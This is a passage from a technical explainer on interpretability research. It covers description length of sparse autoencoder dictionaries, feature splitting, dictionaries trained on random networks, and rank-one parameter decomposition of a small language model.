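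When features form a hierarchy, the sparsest dictionary also may not give the shortest description. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. A conventional dictionary might have separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", with an L0 of 0.5 and a description length of 1.62 bits. Alternatively, the sender could first say whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This raises L0 to 0.75 but shortens the description to 1.5 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical version always has the shorter description, and suggest building autoencoders with such trees.

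Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries partly achieve this in a different way. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains that they were trained with a Matryoshka loss, named after the nested Russian dolls, which also scores smaller dictionaries contained in the full one. This favours keeping broad, reusable latents alongside more specific ones.

The broader idea is much older than sparse autoencoders for language models. In *Developing Population Codes by Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton (1993) trained autoencoders whose hidden units had positions in an imaginary space and whose activity formed a bump of a standard shape. Many units were active at once, but the position of the bump was enough to describe them all, so an L0 count would have overstated the code's description length.

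### Handwritten digits and GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different widths and sparsities to the same mean squared error, 0.015, and found that about 5 bits per strength was precise enough.

The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate width, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower dictionaries had more active latents, which looked like small fragments of digits, and most of the description was spent on how strongly each one was active. In wider, sparser dictionaries, the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset, and more of the description was spent on identifying which ones were active. The description also seemed to start getting longer at about the width where more latents went unused, though the researchers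 didn't test this systematically.

This is encouraging, since nothing in the method refers to pen strokes. But MNIST is a poor fit for the assumption that the decoder's size is negligible. Its images have 784 pixels, so a dictionary of 1,000 latents at 8 bits per number takes 6.3 million bits, or about 105 bits for each of the 60,000 training images. A dictionary of 10,000 latents takes 1,045 bits per image. The formula gives only about 300 bits for a message with 20 latents out of 1,000. Counting the decoder's bits would therefore favour narrower dictionaries, possibly narrower than the one that produced strokes.

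The 2024 paper offers only a calculation for language models, so it doesn't identify a best dictionary width for them. An existing dictionary for GPT-2 had 25,000 latents, with 65 active on average. At 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the 768 raw numbers. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the lookup-table extreme, which has one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens.

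The last figure is too high. Naming one such sequence takes 1,999 bits, and in the discussion under the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, a co-author explained that they had multiplied this by the 7 bits of a strength. Their formula adds the two numbers instead, which gives 2,006 bits. The lookup table still needs more bits than the dictionary, but the difference is much smaller.

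The paper acknowledges that the comparison with raw activations has the problem described earlier, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance. If the variance were equal in all directions, a dense code with the same 7% error would need 1,473 bits instead of 5,376. Leaving out the order of the latents reduces the sparse code to about 1,100 bits. On these figures, the dictionary shortens the message by about 25%, rather than the 74% the original comparison suggested. Unequal variance would shrink the advantage further or remove it.

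### What later work changed

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, addresses two of these weaknesses. It compares dictionaries for the vision model DINOv3 by total description length, which has four parts: which latents are active, how strongly, the error that remains, and the dictionary itself, divided by the number of tokens it serves. The error part is the length needed to correct each reconstruction to a common error level, so a less accurate dictionary gets no unfair advantage.

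To justify the error level they chose, they made DINOv3's activations progressively coarser and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Classifying images and dividing them into regions were almost unaffected until about 20% of the variance was lost, while estimating depth could tolerate only about 10%. The error level matters because it may change which dictionary has the shorter code.

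Fel and colleagues asked whether a dictionary entry should be a single direction or a block of several. A block can represent a property that varies continuously, such as the angle of a curve, and the sender has to name it only once. Naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes 148 bits. If each block contains three directions, naming all 48 individually would take 449 bits. Larger blocks leave less error, but the sender has to specify more coordinates for each one. For one of the three designs they tested, the description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and for another with one to three. Description length changed little around these minima, so the researchers trust the general trend more than any exact block size.

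The same treatment of error can be used to judge a dictionary's width. With 50 active latents, identifying which ones are active takes 300 more bits in Gemma's widest dictionary than in its 16k one. If the remaining error is spread evenly over the 1,152 directions, the wider dictionary would have to cut that error by about 30% to make up for the extra bits. This comparison leaves out the bits needed to describe the decoder.

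Another approach is to penalize dictionary entries during training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) sets the penalty for each entry to its largest activation strength anywhere in the data. An entry that is never active therefore adds no penalty, and using an entry again at the same strength doesn't increase its penalty.

Other work does not count the dictionary toward the description length. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) assume that sender and receiver already share the autoencoder, so its parameters "do not count toward the rate". They measure the length of a message as the number of active latents.

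Their main result counts against using shortness as a stand-in for interpretability. With three concepts but only two latents, an autoencoder can do better by merging concepts A and B into one latent than by giving B its own. In their simplified model, this happens when B appears with A more often than without it. The merged latent describes the pair with one active latent instead of two. Whenever the best autoencoder at a given L0 mixes concepts in this way, one with a separate latent for each concept must have a higher L0 or more error.

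In a toy experiment with 50 known features, about 11 were active at a time, but the autoencoder was limited to one latent per input. The trained dictionary reconstructed the inputs better than a dictionary of the true features did, even though its latents were almost unrelated to those features. When the limit was raised to 11, training found the true features exactly. A method that picks the shortest code within a generous error tolerance could therefore choose a dictionary whose latents badly mix the true features.

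### Two codes for one activation

One of the researchers behind MDL-SAEs later argued that standard autoencoders are "incoherent", in the sense that the same dictionary can give two different explanations of the same activation. Take three latents with the directions

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = (0, 1), \qquad f_3 = f_2 - 3f_1 = (-3, 1).$$

The activation (1, 1) equals $f_1 + f_2$, but it also equals $4f_1 + f_3$. Both codes use two latents and have no error, so the usual criteria can't separate them. (Real dictionaries scale each direction to length 1, which changes the strengths but not the argument.)

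This matters because the latents' labels are rough descriptions, often written by a language model. If every label were perfect, the two explanations would agree. But if $f_1$ means "French", $f_2$ means "cooking" and $f_3$ is labelled "legal text", one code reads as French cooking and the other as very French legal text.

In practice, the encoder produces one code and researchers explain that one, but a different encoder trained for the same dictionary could produce the other. In the two-part scheme, the receiver never gets the encoder, so the choice between the two explanations depends on something outside the explanation.

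One of Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 contains an approximate example. Three of its latents satisfy $f_3 \approx f_2 - 0.01f_1$, and depending on the code, the labels describe either symbols alone or someone expressing inability. This is weaker evidence than the invented case because the factor is only 0.01, so $f_2$ and $f_3$ are nearly the same direction. The example mainly shows that near-duplicates can have very different labels.

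The proposed fix is to choose the code with the shortest description. Suppose that when $f_1$ is active, its strength is about 1 in half of cases and about 4 in one case out of 64. Sending a strength of 1 takes 1 bit and sending a strength of 4 takes 6, so if $f_2$ and $f_3$ take the same number of bits to send, $f_1 + f_2$ has the shorter description by 5 bits. Exact ties are unlikely, so this rule nearly always selects a single code.

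Choosing the shortest code doesn't guarantee that the answer is the one the network uses. The rule also depends on knowing how common each strength is, and researchers usually estimate that from the encoder's own output. An encoder that regularly chose $4f_1 + f_3$ would make a strength of 4 common and so give it a shorter code. Finding the shortest code can also require searching very many combinations, whereas an encoder gives its answer in one step.

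### A shorter record of activations

Someone with the decoder and all the messages can rebuild the activations at one point in Gemma 3 1B for the text the messages cover, but can't run the model on a new sentence, because neither contains the weights that turn text into activations or activations into predictions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the network and the autoencoder as solving two separate coding problems. The layer must carry the information the task needs through a limited number of neurons, while the autoencoder must rebuild the layer's activation from sparse latents. An autoencoder that solves the second problem well may not explain how the network solves the first.

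Even for recording activations, the model itself is a strong alternative to the dictionary. The activation after layer 13 depends only on the text and 678 million of the model's weights, so anyone with both can compute it exactly. The weights take 10.8 billion bits at 16 bits each, and each token of text takes 18 bits because Gemma 3 1B has 262,144 possible tokens.

| Method | Paid once | Paid per token |
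|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0 | 9,216 bits |
| Decoder and active latents | 9.66 billion bits | 1,186 bits |
| Weights and text | 10.8 billion bits | 18 bits |

Raw activations are the shortest option for up to about 1.18 million tokens, and the weights and text are shortest after that. The dictionary is never the shortest of the three, because it becomes shorter than the raw activations only at 1.2 million tokens. It is also the only one that depends on a learned approximation.

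The comparison covers only storage, not the work of running the model and reading the result. Fifty labelled latents are easier to read than 1,152 unlabelled numbers, which is a good reason to use a dictionary even if it saves no space. But the dictionary is fitted to activations from a particular body of text, so some of its latents may reflect patterns in that text that the network doesn't use.

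## Do the extra features belong to the network or to the data?

A dictionary can grow by listing more of what the network uses or more of what the text contains. Apollo Research's January 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes the two as features of the model and features of the activations.

Features of the activations give the shortest description of the activations at one layer. Features of the model are the variables that the model uses in its computations. To find them, one would draw a graph of the whole network, with a node for each feature and a line wherever one feature helps compute another. One would then choose the features that make this graph simplest.

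Extra features can belong to the data rather than the network, because activations carry over patterns from the input whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but its computation doesn't depend on how the two numbers are related. A dictionary trained on its activations could still use many latents to represent the curve.

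### Fifty variables and a thousand animals

Bushnaq, who co-wrote *Circuits in Superposition*, has described an imaginary network that draws any animal on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn these numbers into a picture. These later layers draw a giraffe when the fifty numbers describe one, without having a variable for "giraffe".

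Each request involves one animal, so an autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find latents for "giraffe", "elephant" and so on. A wider one might add "fat giraffe". If the data contained a thousand animals, the dictionary would have twenty times as many entries as the network has variables, and a researcher might conclude that the network holds a thousand animals in superposition. But if someone set the network's fifty variables to the right values for a unicorn, it would draw one, even if its training data contained none. The dictionary has no entry for unicorns, so it wouldn't show that the network can draw them.

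A larger dictionary can also be less precise where precision matters. In one of Apollo Research's examples, the activations lie on a one-dimensional curve in a ten-dimensional space. A dictionary with 500 latents divides the curve into 500 short segments. The network might instead use 100 directions, which are coarser along most of the curve but much finer on a few important stretches. The dictionary would then have five times as many entries as the network uses, but too few on those stretches. Autoencoders trained on the start of GPT-2 Small's residual stream do find latents that divide up the curve along which the model encodes each token's position.

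### How combinations multiply

Another of the post's examples has four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Later layers of the network read colour and shape separately. A dictionary that matches the network would need two active latents per object, such as "red" and "square", while a dictionary with a latent for each combination needs only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it produces latents for the four combinations.

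Both lists have four entries here, so the dictionary is the same size either way. The difference grows quickly with more properties or more values. If $k$ properties have $v$ values each, there are $kv$ separate values but $v^k$ combinations.

| Properties | Values of each | Latents for separate values | Latents for combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
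| 6 | 10 | 60 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

The last row has as many combinations as the widest Gemma 3 1B dictionary has latents. That dictionary contains 2.4 billion numbers, while forty latents of the same kind would contain 92,160. Nobody has shown that the Gemma dictionary consists of such combinations, but the number of latents is weak evidence of the number of variables. Choosing the width by description length may not help, since the combinations can have the shorter description.

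Autoencoders don't always find combinations, as one author of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out in the discussion under the post. Suppose three colours and three shapes are active at once, in every pairing. Representing the pairs takes nine active latents, compared with six for the separate colours and shapes, so training favours the separate values. But the network might be using the pairs. The post argues that activations from a single layer can't show which the network uses, because the network need not use the sparser option.

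One commenter thought the question was moot because the network doesn't contain human concepts in either form, and adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the same information as the effect of "red". The reply was that the same argument would justify using neurons, which record the activations without error and contain every feature in mixed form. The commenter has a point about readability, since people understand "red square" but not most mixtures of neurons. The argument is much weaker on size, because with six properties of ten values each, a researcher who wanted to know what the network does with red would have to add up the effects of 100,000 latents.

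Some extra directions come from the computation itself. Suppose an MLP approximates $x^2$ by adding up the outputs of ten ReLU neurons. The rest of the network uses only that sum, but the ten activations also vary in other directions, and training a dictionary on them doesn't reveal which direction the network uses. In a larger version, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each. A dictionary with ten latents per function would have 800,000 latents for 80,000 useful outputs. Many of these latents would look meaningful because they would be active on the relevant inputs. A commenter expected five to ten latents per function but tentatively doubted that such by-products dominate the dictionaries people have trained.

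### Why a language model may be different

The animal-drawing network performs the same task on every input. A reply to Bushnaq pointed out that a language model can perform a huge number of tasks but performs roughly one at a time. Suppose there are 10,000 tasks with fifty variables each. A code with a separate number for every variable would need 500,000 numbers, and nearly all would be meaningless at any given moment. The height of an animal, for example, has no value in the middle of a Latin sentence. The network has far fewer dimensions, so it has to reuse them for different tasks. Each variable is then sparse because its task is rare, even if all fifty are active whenever the task comes up. On this view, a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of latents could be a list of the network's own variables.

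The same reply argued that a limited dictionary discourages splitting. A million latents spread over 10,000 tasks would allow 100 per task, which is enough for fifty variables but not for a thousand animals. A larger dictionary weakens this protection. Ten million latents would allow 1,000 per task, enough for every animal, although some of the extra latents would presumably go to rarer tasks instead.

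A language model might also use both the animals and their attributes. In a later example, Bushnaq imagined a model that represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty attributes. Some of its circuits use the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants, while others use the "furry" direction to predict that an animal will bother people with allergies. Both sets of features belong to the network, but no dictionary can list both at their true strengths, because the animal directions alone add up to the whole activation, and so do the attribute directions.

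A dictionary could list everything at half strength, with 1,050 entries. A circuit that reads only "elephant" would then appear to get half its input from that entry and half from the fifty attributes. Critics objected that if "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, the model has no separate concept of an elephant. Bushnaq answered that this particular sum is special because circuits read it. If he is right, a latent that is essential for explaining one circuit can clutter the explanation of another.

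### Filtering latents by their effects

An obvious remedy is to keep only the latents that affect the network's output. End-to-end autoencoders pursue this during training by scoring the dictionary on how well it preserves that output, either in addition to or instead of how well it reconstructs the network's activations.

This can greatly change the number of latents. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Braun and colleagues examined the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model. Replacing its value with values from other texts had no functional effect after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 latents for this direction, while an end-to-end dictionary used two. The ordinary training loss falls as latents explain more variance, so training can assign hundreds of them to a direction that the network hardly uses.

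More recent work also distinguishes variance from effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues review, measured how changes in a model's activations affect its chance of producing each word, now or later in the text. They then split the activation pattern for a concept into a part built from the directions with these effects and a remainder. The first part typically held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

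Only a small fraction of the dictionary directions examined lined up with the small part. The others mostly represented low-level syntax and bookkeeping. This suggests that much of a dictionary may have little to do with which concept the model mentions, though these directions could still be useful to the network, which has to get its grammar right.

Filtering latents by their effect on the output can keep some that the network doesn't use. Deleting the "red square" latent removes both redness and squareness from the activation, so the output would change even if the network never used the combination. Transcoders don't solve the problem either. A commenter gave the example of an MLP that only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve. A transcoder could split the input curve into segments and predict the rotated segments as output. The post's authors agreed that ordinary transcoders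 share many of the weaknesses of autoencoders, but they consider them a step in the right direction.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

If a dictionary mostly catalogues the data, one should be able to get a similar dictionary from an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

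- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained tables for reading and predicting tokens left in place
- a control in which each token enters the trained model as fresh random noise, so that even two occurrences of the same word have nothing in common.

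Each dictionary had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active at a time. For one layer of the largest model, that comes to 262,144 latents and 2.1 billion parameters.

To score a latent, a language model wrote an explanation of it from examples, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activate the latent. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On several other standard measures, the random networks were also closer to the trained model than to the control. A network that has learned nothing about language can therefore have a dictionary as large as a trained network's, with about the same interpretability score.

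The latents themselves differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each one. In the trained models, latents in later layers activated on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract properties. In the random models, latents usually activated on one token or a few. For example, one latent from the random model activated on the word "trainers", while one from the trained model activated on phrases about economic development.

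A network with random weights still produces similar activations whenever it processes the same token, so an autoencoder can find latents for individual words in those activations. Small-scale experiments suggest that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser. A latent for "trainers" therefore correctly describes the untrained network's activations, but it is not a result of training the network.

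The result shows that a high average score is poor evidence of learned computation. It doesn't show that the latents of trained models come from the data, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they don't claim this. According to a comment in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the finding, other interpretability researchers considered the result valid but thought the automated explanation method accounted for part of it. The scores separated trained from random models more clearly in the smallest Pythia model.

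### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. In one baseline, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values while the rest of the autoencoder learned. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A third baseline fixed the encoder, which decides when each latent is active.

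| Dictionary | Share of variance explained | Score for causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of autoencoder. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. The dictionary with nearly random directions scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. On detecting a concept from a single latent, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained dictionary 0.72.

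Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the detection scores partly reflect the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. When researchers search for a concept and find a matching latent, the match may therefore be due more to the dictionary's size than to the network.

The other results are less damaging than they seem, because keeping directions "near random" still leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.02, and even the closest of 73,728 random directions would overlap with a given feature by about 0.1. Training can therefore raise a latent's overlap with a feature from almost zero to 0.6 without breaking the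 constraint. Fixing the directions completely is the harsher test, and the dictionary trained that way did clearly worse at explaining variance and editing facts.

Shi and colleagues add that the thresholds and the unfrozen half of each autoencoder still learned from the data. They also cite an experiment on controlling a known circuit, in which a dictionary with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a judgment of autoencoders.

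They also trained autoencoders on artificial activations, where the true features are known. There were 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each dictionary had 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. So a dictionary can have as many latents as there are true features and still fail to recover most of them.

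This test is very crowded. By the earlier storage formula $n > 8k\ln m$, reading 20 active features out of 3,200 reliably with simple linear readouts would take about 1,300 dimensions, and the test has only 100. The directions could still be found when all the features were equally common. In that case, the autoencoder that recovered 43% in the harder test recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

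### Whether splitting ever stops

Features keep splitting as dictionaries widen, and Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the splitting would end at some ideal set. Dorrell (*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, 2026) shows that the usual training objective gives no reason to expect this. His analysis covers dictionaries with a penalty on the sum of the latents' strengths.

Suppose an activation is 3 units along one latent's direction and 4 units along another, perpendicular one. The penalty for using both latents is proportional to 3 + 4 = 7. A new latent that points straight at the activation needs a strength of only 5, because the straight line is shorter, and its reconstruction is just as accurate. If there is no penalty for adding latents to the dictionary, adding the new one always lowers the loss. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, one optimal solution has a latent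 for every data point.

For the widest dictionaries in Google's previous suite, each trained on 16 billion tokens, that could mean up to 16 billion latents. Those latents would have 37 trillion parameters at the width of Gemma 3 1B's residual stream. The best dictionary can be much smaller if many activations lie in the same direction from a central point, since one latent can cover them. A stronger sparsity penalty also reduces the number of latents, because it leaves small deviations from that point without one. In a toy dataset shaped like a cross, an autoencoder with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. In this calculation, the number of latents at which splitting stops therefore depends on the shape of the data and the strength of the penalty, not on how the network uses its activations.

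Dorrell also explains why general and specific latents rarely coexist. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" latent would be active only when a "dog" latent was. A dictionary with this arrangement can always improve, either by replacing "dog" with separate breed latents or by making "dog" inactive for labradors. So the lack of a general "dog" latent isn't evidence that the network lacks the concept.

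He checked this on a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. On the kind of web text used to train the dictionary, none of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the rule that neither latent may be active only when the other is. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loanwords was active so widely on French text that it was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The network stayed the same and only the text changed, which is good evidence that the dictionary's categories partly reflect its training text.

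*Superposition as Lossy Compression* gives some evidence that the number of features can level off as the dictionary grows. The researchers trained 64-neuron networks on a few small logic tasks, which limit how many meaningful features there can be, and then trained dictionaries from half to sixteen times as wide as the network. With a moderate sparsity penalty, the number of features levelled off. With a weak penalty it kept growing, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. The researchers compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer with a finer ruler. They interpret the plateau as a property of the network, but they could recognise a suitable penalty because they knew what the tasks required, and nobody has such a reference for a language model.

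Nor do reconstruction errors in large models reveal a natural width. Shi and colleagues report a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, in which the share of variance left unexplained by $m$ latents is

$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}.$$

This gives an error of 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The error falls smoothly towards about 19%, with no point at which the dictionary looks complete.

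The features a dictionary contains also depend on the type of autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design assumes a particular arrangement of concepts. Two common types assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. A third, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. When these assumptions fail, an autoencoder can miss concepts that another design would find, so two dictionaries of equal width may represent different concepts.

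Splitting also makes it harder to identify the latents that a network doesn't use. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) looks for latents with a strong role in attention by examining the weights that act on each one. A smaller share passed this test in Llama 3.1 8B, whose dictionary had 32,768 latents, than in Gemma 2 9B, whose dictionary had 16,384. Splitting is one possible explanation. If one feature is split among several latents, each has only part of the feature's effect on attention, and a test that considers them separately may reject them all even though the network uses the feature.

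If half of the latents in the widest Gemma 3 1B dictionary were combinations or patterns that the network ignores, they would account for 1.2 billion numbers, more than the model has parameters. None of these experiments measures the true share of such latents, and removing them wouldn't add the features the dictionary missed. Apollo Research's most direct proposal was to decompose the weights into circuits without first finding features in the activations.

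## Can the weights be split into parts no larger than the model?

Researchers can write a network's weights as a sum of simple parts, an approach called parameter decomposition. As of July 2026, the largest language model anyone had fully decomposed had 28 million weights outside its token table, and the parts in use contained roughly as many numbers in total. However, these parts reproduced the model only approximately, and the researchers needed another network of about 539 million parameters to determine which parts mattered on each token.

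### A description length for weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, started from the minimum description length principle. They argue that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate but longer than necessary, and that its units are polysemantic. They look for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible.

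Dropping any one of the three requirements allows a useless solution. If the components didn't have to be simple, the whole network could count as one component, which would be as complicated as before. If there were no pressure to use few components on each input, every weight could be its own component, and each input would require a huge number of them. If the components didn't have to add up to the original weights, they could describe a different network that happens to give the same outputs.

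The quantity to minimise on an input $x$ is

$$\sum_{c} s_c(x) \sum_{l} \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l}).$$

Here $P_{c,l}$ is the part of weight matrix $l$ that belongs to component $c$, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 if the component is in use on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of pieces that add up to it, where each piece is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. A matrix with $n$ rows, $m$ columns and rank $r$ can be written with $r(n + m)$ numbers, so the formula roughly measures how many numbers a reader has to examine to follow the model's computation on one input.

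Suppose a matrix of rank 100 does ten unrelated jobs, one at a time, and each job needs rank 10. Splitting the matrix into one component per job reduces the rank used on each input from 100 to 10, while the ranks of the ten components still add up to 100.

Braun and colleagues called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
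2. Keep only the components with the largest effects and run the network with their sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components so that this reduced network gives the original output, while all the components together still add up to the original weights and the rank of those in use stays low.

(Rank only changes in whole steps, which makes it hard to train on, so they used a smooth substitute.)

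They tested the method on three toy networks where they believed they knew the right answer. In the toy model of superposition, the method gave one component per feature. For the triangle network from the beginning, that would mean three components, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere.

Another test used the network with 50 neurons and 100 features that Bhagat and colleagues later re-examined. The decomposition gave a component for each of the 100 functions. But the network was probably learning an accidental mixing of its inputs instead of computing 100 separate functions, so this result is weaker evidence than it first seemed. The third network spread its computations over several layers, and the components also spanned several layers.

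The method was impractical for anything larger because it stored each component as a full set of weights. For a network with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would require storing about 280 billion numbers, even if nearly all of them were zero. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components to keep on each input.

### Rank-one parts and random ablation

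Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, fixed these problems in June 2025. They split each weight matrix separately, into pieces of rank one called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$$

Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, $V_c$, and writes the result along another, $U_c$. In a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to specify. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computation in superposition. If a mechanism needs several matrices, or more than rank one in a single matrix, its subcomponents have to be grouped afterwards.

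The other main change is the test for whether a part is in use. Gradients can be a poor guide to what would happen if a part were removed, so the stochastic method trains a small network to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, a number between 0 and 1. If the importance is 0, ablating the subcomponent (removing it or turning it down) should not change the output. Training tests this by turning down the supposedly unimportant subcomponents by random amounts, and it penalises high importance values so that as many subcomponents as possible count as unimportant.

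Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the expected parts in all three earlier toy models and in two harder ones that the original method had struggled with. When they later tried language models, random ablation missed serious faults.

### Adding an adversary

Adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, is the method that worked on a whole language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues developed it at Goodfire with researchers from the training programme MATS, and describe it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). It has five steps.

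1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder, $\Delta$, which makes the sum exact:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{T} + \Delta$$

2. For every token, have a separate network predict the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent. The remainder always has importance 0.

3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays fully on, and one with importance 0 can end up at any strength. Run the model with the masked weights and penalise any change in its predictions.

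4. Do the same with values of $r_c$ chosen by an optimiser to do as much damage as possible.

5. Penalise high importance values, a large remainder, and subcomponents that are important too often.

Step 4 is necessary because random masks let errors cancel. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each change an output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. With random masks, the total change is typically about 0.03. An adversary can keep the 50 that push it upwards and remove the rest, which changes the output by 0.5. Without this step, Bushnaq and colleagues got decompositions in which an adversary could make the predictions worse than random.

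The frequency penalty discourages merging unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent. Two such mechanisms can sometimes be added together and still have rank one, and the importance penalty doesn't favor separating them. It is the same for one merged subcomponent that is important on 1,000 tokens as for two subcomponents that are each important on 500. The frequency penalty multiplies each count by roughly its logarithm, so it is $1{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}001 \approx 9{,}970$ for the merged subcomponent and about 8,970 in total for the separate ones.

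### Counting the parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters for the test. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its layers, a total of 28.3 million weights, but left out the table that turns tokens into activations and activations into predictions. That table has 38.6 million parameters, more than half of the model.

The residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. A subcomponent of an attention matrix therefore has 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents and counted 9,972 as in use at the end of training because their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 were active on each token.

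The 9,972 subcomponents would contain 15.3 million numbers if all were in attention matrices, and 38.3 million if all were in MLP matrices. The counts for each layer narrow this range. Layer 1 (the second of the four) has 848 subcomponents in use. The web edition of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lists 15, 48, 226 and 97 of them in the layer's four attention matrices, which leaves 462 in the MLP. Together, the 848 contain 2.4 million numbers, a third as many as the layer's 7.1 million weights.

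In the other layers, attention can contain only as many subcomponents as its matrices were allowed. Layer 0 has 3,709 in use, but its attention matrices were allowed only 3,072, so at least 637 must be in the MLP. Applying this limit to every layer gives a total between 18.8 and 37.4 million.

| | Subcomponents | Numbers | Compared with the 28.3 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 38,912 | 121 million | 4.3× |
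| In use | 9,972 | 18.8–37.4 million | 0.7–1.3× |
| Active on an average token | 205 | 0.3–0.8 million | 0.01–0.03× |

If the other layers had the same mix of attention and MLP subcomponents as layer 1, the total in use would be 27.8 million, almost exactly the size of the weights. But layer 1 may be unusual. It has far fewer subcomponents in use than the other layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that its decomposition is partly faulty.

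The rank-one format doesn't guarantee a result of this size. A matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns has $nm$ weights, so its subcomponents take up less space than the matrix only if there are fewer than

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}$$

of them. That is 384 for this model's attention matrices and 614 for its MLP matrices. (For an MLP matrix in Gemma 3 1B, it would be 987.) The decomposition uses 416 per matrix on average. If the network carried out anything close to one separate operation per weight, the theoretical limit, a list of rank-one parts would be far larger than the network. Instead there is one subcomponent in use for every 2,800 weights.

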